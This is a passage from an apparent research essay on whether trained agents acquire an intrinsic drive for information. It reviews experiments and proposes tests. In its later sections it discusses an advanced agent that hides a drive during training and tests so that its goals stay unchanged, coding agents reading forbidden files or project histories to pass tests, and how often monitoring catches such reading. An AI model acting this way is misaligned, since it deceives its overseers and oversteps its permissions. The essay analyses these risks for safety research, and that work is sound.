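An agent that already knows the answer has no reason to look, with or without a drive for information, so one that looks anyway is probably acting out of habit. But this test works only if the message giving the answer is completely reliable. In the bandit with a safe arm and an unknown arm, a message that is right 95% of the time raises the probability that the unknown arm is good from 30% to only about 89%, because good arms are uncommon. With one pull left, checking first is worth about 0.055 in expected reward, so giving up 0.01 of reward to check is sensible.

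A more direct test uses a sealed box containing a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. The result affects nothing else, and looking inside reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that maximises task reward should leave the box closed, while one with a β above 0.1 should open it. Opening it once proves little, since the agent may have acted at random or may expect the coin to matter later. The test should therefore include many such boxes, so that the agent can learn that the coins never matter.

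Changing the contents would help to identify the cause:

| What is in the box | Maximises task reward | Opens boxes out of habit | Seeks new sights | Values information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin, heads or tails unknown | Closed | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| A coin the agent has already seen there | Closed | Opens | Closed | Closed |
| An unfamiliar object, described fully in advance | Closed | Opens | Opens | Closed |

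Researchers could build a similar test from Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' bandit. In half of the training bandits, a light would signal that the informative arm reveals the previous bandit's target, which is useless in the current one. Pulling the arm would still give up immediate reward, so training on reward should teach the network to skip it when the light is on. If the network kept pulling the arm with the light on after long training, researchers would first need to check whether it had learned poorly, for example by testing whether it had learned to respond to other lights.

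If a test replaces the agent's reward, as the proposed test with the sign, the lamp and the clock does, the new reward has to be obvious and easy to collect. Otherwise, an agent that has lost its old reward and not yet found another has a good reason to look everywhere, and would do so even without a drive for information.

An agent built with a curiosity reward can serve as a positive control, a case where the test should detect a drive for information. Suppose researchers train an agent with a bonus of 0.15 for each bit of uncertainty it removes. It should open the box with the unknown coin when doing so reduces its reward by 0.1, and leave it closed when the reduction is 0.2. If it doesn't, the test may be too insensitive to detect a drive in other agents.

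The bonus has to reward learning, not just surprise or novelty, and it has to last until the end of training, unlike HyperX's.

### Tests on language models

In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in the missing letters in words, then let them ask to see the correct answer. Asking had no effect on any reward, so the researchers treated it as a sign of a drive to reduce uncertainty.

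In another game, a model in an imaginary submarine chose between two windows. One would show a type of fish named in advance, and the other would show an unpredictable type. The models generally scored higher for curiosity in the word game, but most chose the unpredictable window less often than people did.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues interpret this as strong information-seeking combined with caution about thrills. However, the unpredictable window is also more informative, because the model already knows what it will see through the other. A model that valued information for its own sake should tend to choose the unpredictable window, so the two games give conflicting evidence about whether this model does.

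A model also lost no points by asking for the answer. The paper's example question asks whether the model needs to see the answer or thinks it knows it, and a model could say yes because that is the natural reply when unsure. Deducting a few points for each answer it asked to see would make the game a much better test, especially if the researchers also offered answers that the model had already seen.

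The models also rated their own curiosity on a questionnaire designed for people. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to act as a curious student, or as a human without emotions, changed its ratings substantially. Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' curiosity comes from fitting human data and from safety training, and is not an intrinsic drive. The ratings are poor evidence for a drive because they change with the assigned role, but this does not rule one out, since a model can misreport its own tendencies.

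Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied the reverse case, in which useful information turns up unexpectedly. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that type computer commands, the agents came across a solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

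Some of the agents may have avoided these solutions because using them looked like cheating. Engländer instead describes a lack of "environmental curiosity", which depended on the agents' tools, the computation they could use while working, and their training data. If that is right, the agents often fail to follow up useful information, which is hard to reconcile with a strong and general drive to find things out.

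### The agents against the criteria

In the table below, "shown" means that agents displayed the behaviour in an experiment, whatever the cause, and "contradicted" means that they had a clear opportunity to display it but mostly did not. The success rates of LaMer and PAPRIKA on unfamiliar tasks do not measure whether they looked for information under a new reward, so that cell is "untested".

The entry for search agents is mixed because two experiments gave different results. Agents trained with a useless search engine stopped using it, but agents given a useless source only after training mostly kept querying it. A habit of using the whole budget explains the second result better than an interest in unrelated paragraphs does.

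| Agent | Pays for information | Seeks it under new rewards | Persists when it is useless | Finds varied means | Lets it compete with other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit network with an informative arm | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| RL² agents with a guaranteed arm | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Wu, Wang and Yao's query-buying agents | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
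| LaMer, PAPRIKA and coding agents | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Language-model search agents | Shown | Untested | Contradicted during training, shown afterwards | Untested | Untested |
| Agents with a curiosity reward | Shown | Untested | Shown, for random noise | Untested | Shown |
| HyperX agents after the bonus faded | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
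| Mice, for comparison | Shown | Untested | Shown | Untested | Shown |

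## The argument from useful information to a general drive

No agent trained only on task reward has met all the criteria for a drive for information, mostly because nobody has run the tests. The way researchers train these agents still provides an argument for expecting such a drive. It has five premises:

1. Many training tasks contain uncertainty.
2. Gathering information raises the agent's return in them.
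3. Training reinforces what raises return.
4. What training reinforces generalises as a tendency that is not tied to any one task.
5. That tendency persists, and competes with the agent's other aims, where information does not pay.

The first three premises explain learned exploration. The argument needs the other two to get from there to a drive.

### How much of the argument Bostrom and Ngo endorse

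Two well-known works on the goals of advanced AI each contain only part of this argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their final goals, because it improves their decisions.

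This is close to the second premise. However, Bostrom derives it from how an intelligent agent would reason about its goals, so it doesn't support the premises about training. He also rejects the step to the fifth premise. He writes that an agent might not value knowledge for its own sake, so there is no general reason to expect it to seek knowledge that doesn't help with its goals. He lists scientific curiosity among the human values that a superintelligence might not share. He objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns.

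*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) comes closer to the full argument, mainly in its first version, which Ngo wrote alone. That version argues that training reinforces goals that are useful across many environments, such as curiosity and making money, even though designers want agents to pursue curiosity only as a means. One example is how agents experiment after training in XLand, DeepMind's large collection of simulated games.

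Ngo also gives a reason to expect such goals to expand. A goal like "understand the world" is not limited to one time or place, and he sees little reason to think a highly capable agent would learn a version with a built-in stopping point.

Ngo therefore endorses something like the second, third and fourth premises for curiosity, and offers some support for the fifth. But he is forecasting the behaviour of systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and does not claim that existing networks have such a drive. In a later version, Ngo and two co-authors suggest that an agent trained with an explicit curiosity reward might keep pursuing novelty when it conflicts with what people want. That case doesn't need the five premises, because the designers have rewarded exploration directly.

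### From uncertainty to reinforcement

Some training tasks leave the agent with nothing to find out. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, for example, gave their model the full contents of the files it had to change. But the first premise is only about "many" tasks, and in most coding and research tasks the agent starts without some of the relevant facts.

A bigger problem is that researchers may select tasks in which seeking information nearly always helps. Zheng, Fu and colleagues, for example, removed questions that their model had answered without searching.

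The second premise leaves out the time and effort it can take to acquire or store information. Bostrom points out that an agent may prefer to know less for this reason. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Even if gathering information raises return on average, which a defender can say is all the argument needs, training can favour an agent with no drive for information. Suppose looking lowers reward by 0.1, but the information gained raises it by 0.5 in two thirds of tasks and by nothing in the rest. An agent that always looks earns about 0.23 more per task than one that never looks. An agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart, and looks only in the first, earns about 0.27 more than one that never looks, so training on return favours this selective agent over the one that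 always looks.

The third premise has exceptions too. Training can discourage exploration before an agent has learned to use what it finds, as happened to most of Norman and Clune's RL² agents. Pretraining and demonstrations can get an agent past this stage, so a narrower version of the premise still holds for many current agents. The narrower version is that training reinforces what raised return in the attempts the agent made, with the skills it had at the time.

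### When two explanations always coincide

The fourth premise has some experimental support. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues found that training a model on guessing games and other text tasks improved its success on a bandit problem it had not trained on. Ngo attributes this kind of generalisation to capable agents learning high-level concepts that apply in many domains.

However, at least two general tendencies could produce it. The first is to reduce uncertainty, and the second is to reduce it only when that will raise return. An agent could apply the second to every new task and still ignore useless information. The fourth premise can therefore be true while the fifth is false.

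If β is again the reward an agent would give up for one bit of information, the agent looks when

V + βI > c

where V is the expected gain in task reward from looking, I is the expected information in bits, and c is the price. If V is greater than c in every training task, an agent that seeks only reward (β = 0) and one with a positive β both look every time. They take the same actions and collect the same rewards. Watching them in training cannot show which is which, and the training reward cannot favour either one, however long training continues.

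The same ambiguity affects anyone who tries to infer goals from choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. The assistant cannot tell from the choice alone whether to cook vegetables more often or look for a healthier ice cream.

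When two goals coincide in training, an agent can learn the wrong one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end rather than to collect the coin.

According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), when two goals fit the training data equally well, the one an agent learns depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others. The paper adds that a proxy for the intended goal may be easier to learn, and that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

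This somewhat supports the argument for a drive, because "look when unsure" seems a simpler rule than deciding each time whether looking is worthwhile. But an agent that already estimates the return from its other actions could treat looking as one more action, without any special rule. It isn't clear which a large network would learn more easily.

### A training set that separates them

To separate the two tendencies, researchers would have to include tasks in which the agent gives up more reward to get information than the information brings. One such task adapts the earlier example of a room with two doors and a sign. The agent knows in advance what kind of sign it is and how much reward it will lose by walking over to read it. The table compares an agent that seeks only reward with one that also values information at 0.2 per bit.

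| What the sign shows | Gain in task reward | Price | Seeks only reward | Also values information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right door | 0.5 | 0.1 | Reads | Reads |
| The right door, but the sign is far away | 0.5 | 0.6 | Guesses | Reads |
| The result of an irrelevant coin toss | 0 | 0.1 | Ignores it | Reads |
| The right door, which the agent already knows | 0 | 0.1 | Ignores it | Ignores it |

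If training includes only the first kind of room, both agents average 0.9. In the second and third kinds, the agent that values information earns 0.1 less than the agent that seeks only reward, so training on a mixture would favour seeking only reward. The fourth kind would discourage a mere habit of reading signs.

This training set would not reduce β to zero. An agent that valued information at 0.05 per bit would make the same choices as one that sought only reward, because the penalty for the useless sign is 0.1. Useless signs with smaller penalties would set a tighter limit on β.

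The separating rooms also have to be common enough to affect training. If only one room in 1,000 had the coin-toss sign, reading it would lower average reward by 0.0001 per room. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for tasks where two goals require different behavior. In one of its games, a mouse should find some cheese but may learn to go to the corner instead. Every training method did well on levels where both goals required the same behavior, so success there did not show which goal the mouse had learned. On distinguishing levels, policies that did badly at finding the cheese tended to do well at reaching the corner, which shows that they had learned a different goal and were not simply incompetent.

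That paper's remedy is to minimise the largest regret on any level instead of the average. In the sign example, reading the coin-toss sign produces a regret of 0.1, however rare that room is.

Training in these rooms would change the agent, so researchers should freeze an existing agent's weights when they use the rooms to test what it has learned. Even then, a very capable agent might hide a drive. Ngo suggests that an agent that understands its own training could earn high reward in order to stop training from changing its goals. Such an agent might ignore the coin-toss signs during training and tests, and read them later. This would require a goal that extends beyond the current episode and a good understanding of training, so the concern applies to advanced systems, not small bandit networks.

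### From useful to useless information

The main difficulty for the fifth premise is that training tends to remove information-gathering that doesn't increase reward, as long as the agent does enough of it. The agents trained with a search engine that returned random passages soon stopped searching.

A defender can answer that training corrects behavior only in the situations it covers. Ngo and colleagues note that training can reinforce a goal that doesn't match reward perfectly. An agent could learn the general goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases in which that goal failed. In the room with the signs, it might learn to ignore signs about coin tosses but still read those about dice.

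Their paper also describes an agent trained in a game where it collected keys and used them to open boxes. During training, there were always more boxes than keys, so an extra key was always useful. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys, even though it could no longer use most of them.

The closest equivalent with information is Search-R1. After training with a useful source, it kept querying a useless one, though perhaps only because it had learned to search until the deadline. Both results support the claim that a learned behaviour persists, which is only part of the fifth premise.

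Marklund and colleagues show how much damage an agent can do by treating a means as an end. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state that costs 1, and reaches a goal worth M before returning to the start. Suppose the wait lasts 98 steps on average and M is 200. A full cycle then takes 100 steps, and the agent earns

(200 − 1)/100 = 1.99 per step

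If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 10, staying there scores 10 per step, while completing the cycle scores only (200 + 10)/100 = 2.1 per step. The agent therefore stays, even though it really loses 1 on every step. If the intermediate state were reading a useful sign, the agent would read it forever and never open a door.

The error in this example is in the reward function. The fifth premise assumes a correct reward function, so the error would have to arise in the network during training. The example shows why such an error could be serious, but gives no reason to think that training on task reward produces it.

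### Why the safety concern does not need a drive

An agent that gathers information only when it is useful may still gather it without permission. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests 60% of the time, and reading a forbidden file would raise that to 90%. If passing earns a reward of 1, reading the file adds 0.3 to the agent's expected reward. An agent that seeks only reward will read it unless the expected penalty is greater than 0.3. If monitoring catches one reading in five, the penalty has to be more than 1.5 to deter it.

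Du, Jiang and colleagues' agents read project histories that could contain the solution, which fits this account. The behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also fits it, if METR is right that they wanted to know how the evaluation would score them.

An agent can also keep seeking useful information for a very long time. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test makes it slightly more certain of success, so an agent with nothing better to do might never stop, and might acquire more resources to run the tests. To an observer, this would look much like a drive for information. However, a small penalty for each test would eventually stop the testing, because each new test adds less benefit than the last.

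This responsiveness is the best reply to the safety concern. Zeng, You and colleagues cut one model's tool calls by two-thirds with a penalty during training. Designers can also take away the opportunity, as Du, Jiang and colleagues did by hiding the project history. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a more general reason for optimism. Someone who wants cocoa powder only to bake a chocolate cake has a reason not to ruin the eggs while getting it. The post suggests that an agent could be built entirely around such goals, which would avoid interfering with one another.

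This restraint extends only to damage that affects the agent's goal. In the same example, a baker who cares only about the cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Likewise, an agent that gathers information for the sake of a test score has a reason to avoid damage that would lower the score, but no reason to respect someone's privacy if the score doesn't depend on it. Restraint also requires the agent to take the downsides of gathering information into account. Several of Zhang, Wan and colleagues' small models searched until the deadline even though the prompt specified a penalty for each search.

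A drive for information would make the agent harder to control. If the forbidden file contained one bit of information and the agent valued information at 0.2 per bit, the expected penalty would have to exceed 0.5, rather than 0.3, to deter it. Designers could stop an agent that sought only reward from reading the file by making it useless for earning reward, provided the agent knew it was useless. An agent with the drive would still read it unless the expected penalty exceeded 0.2.
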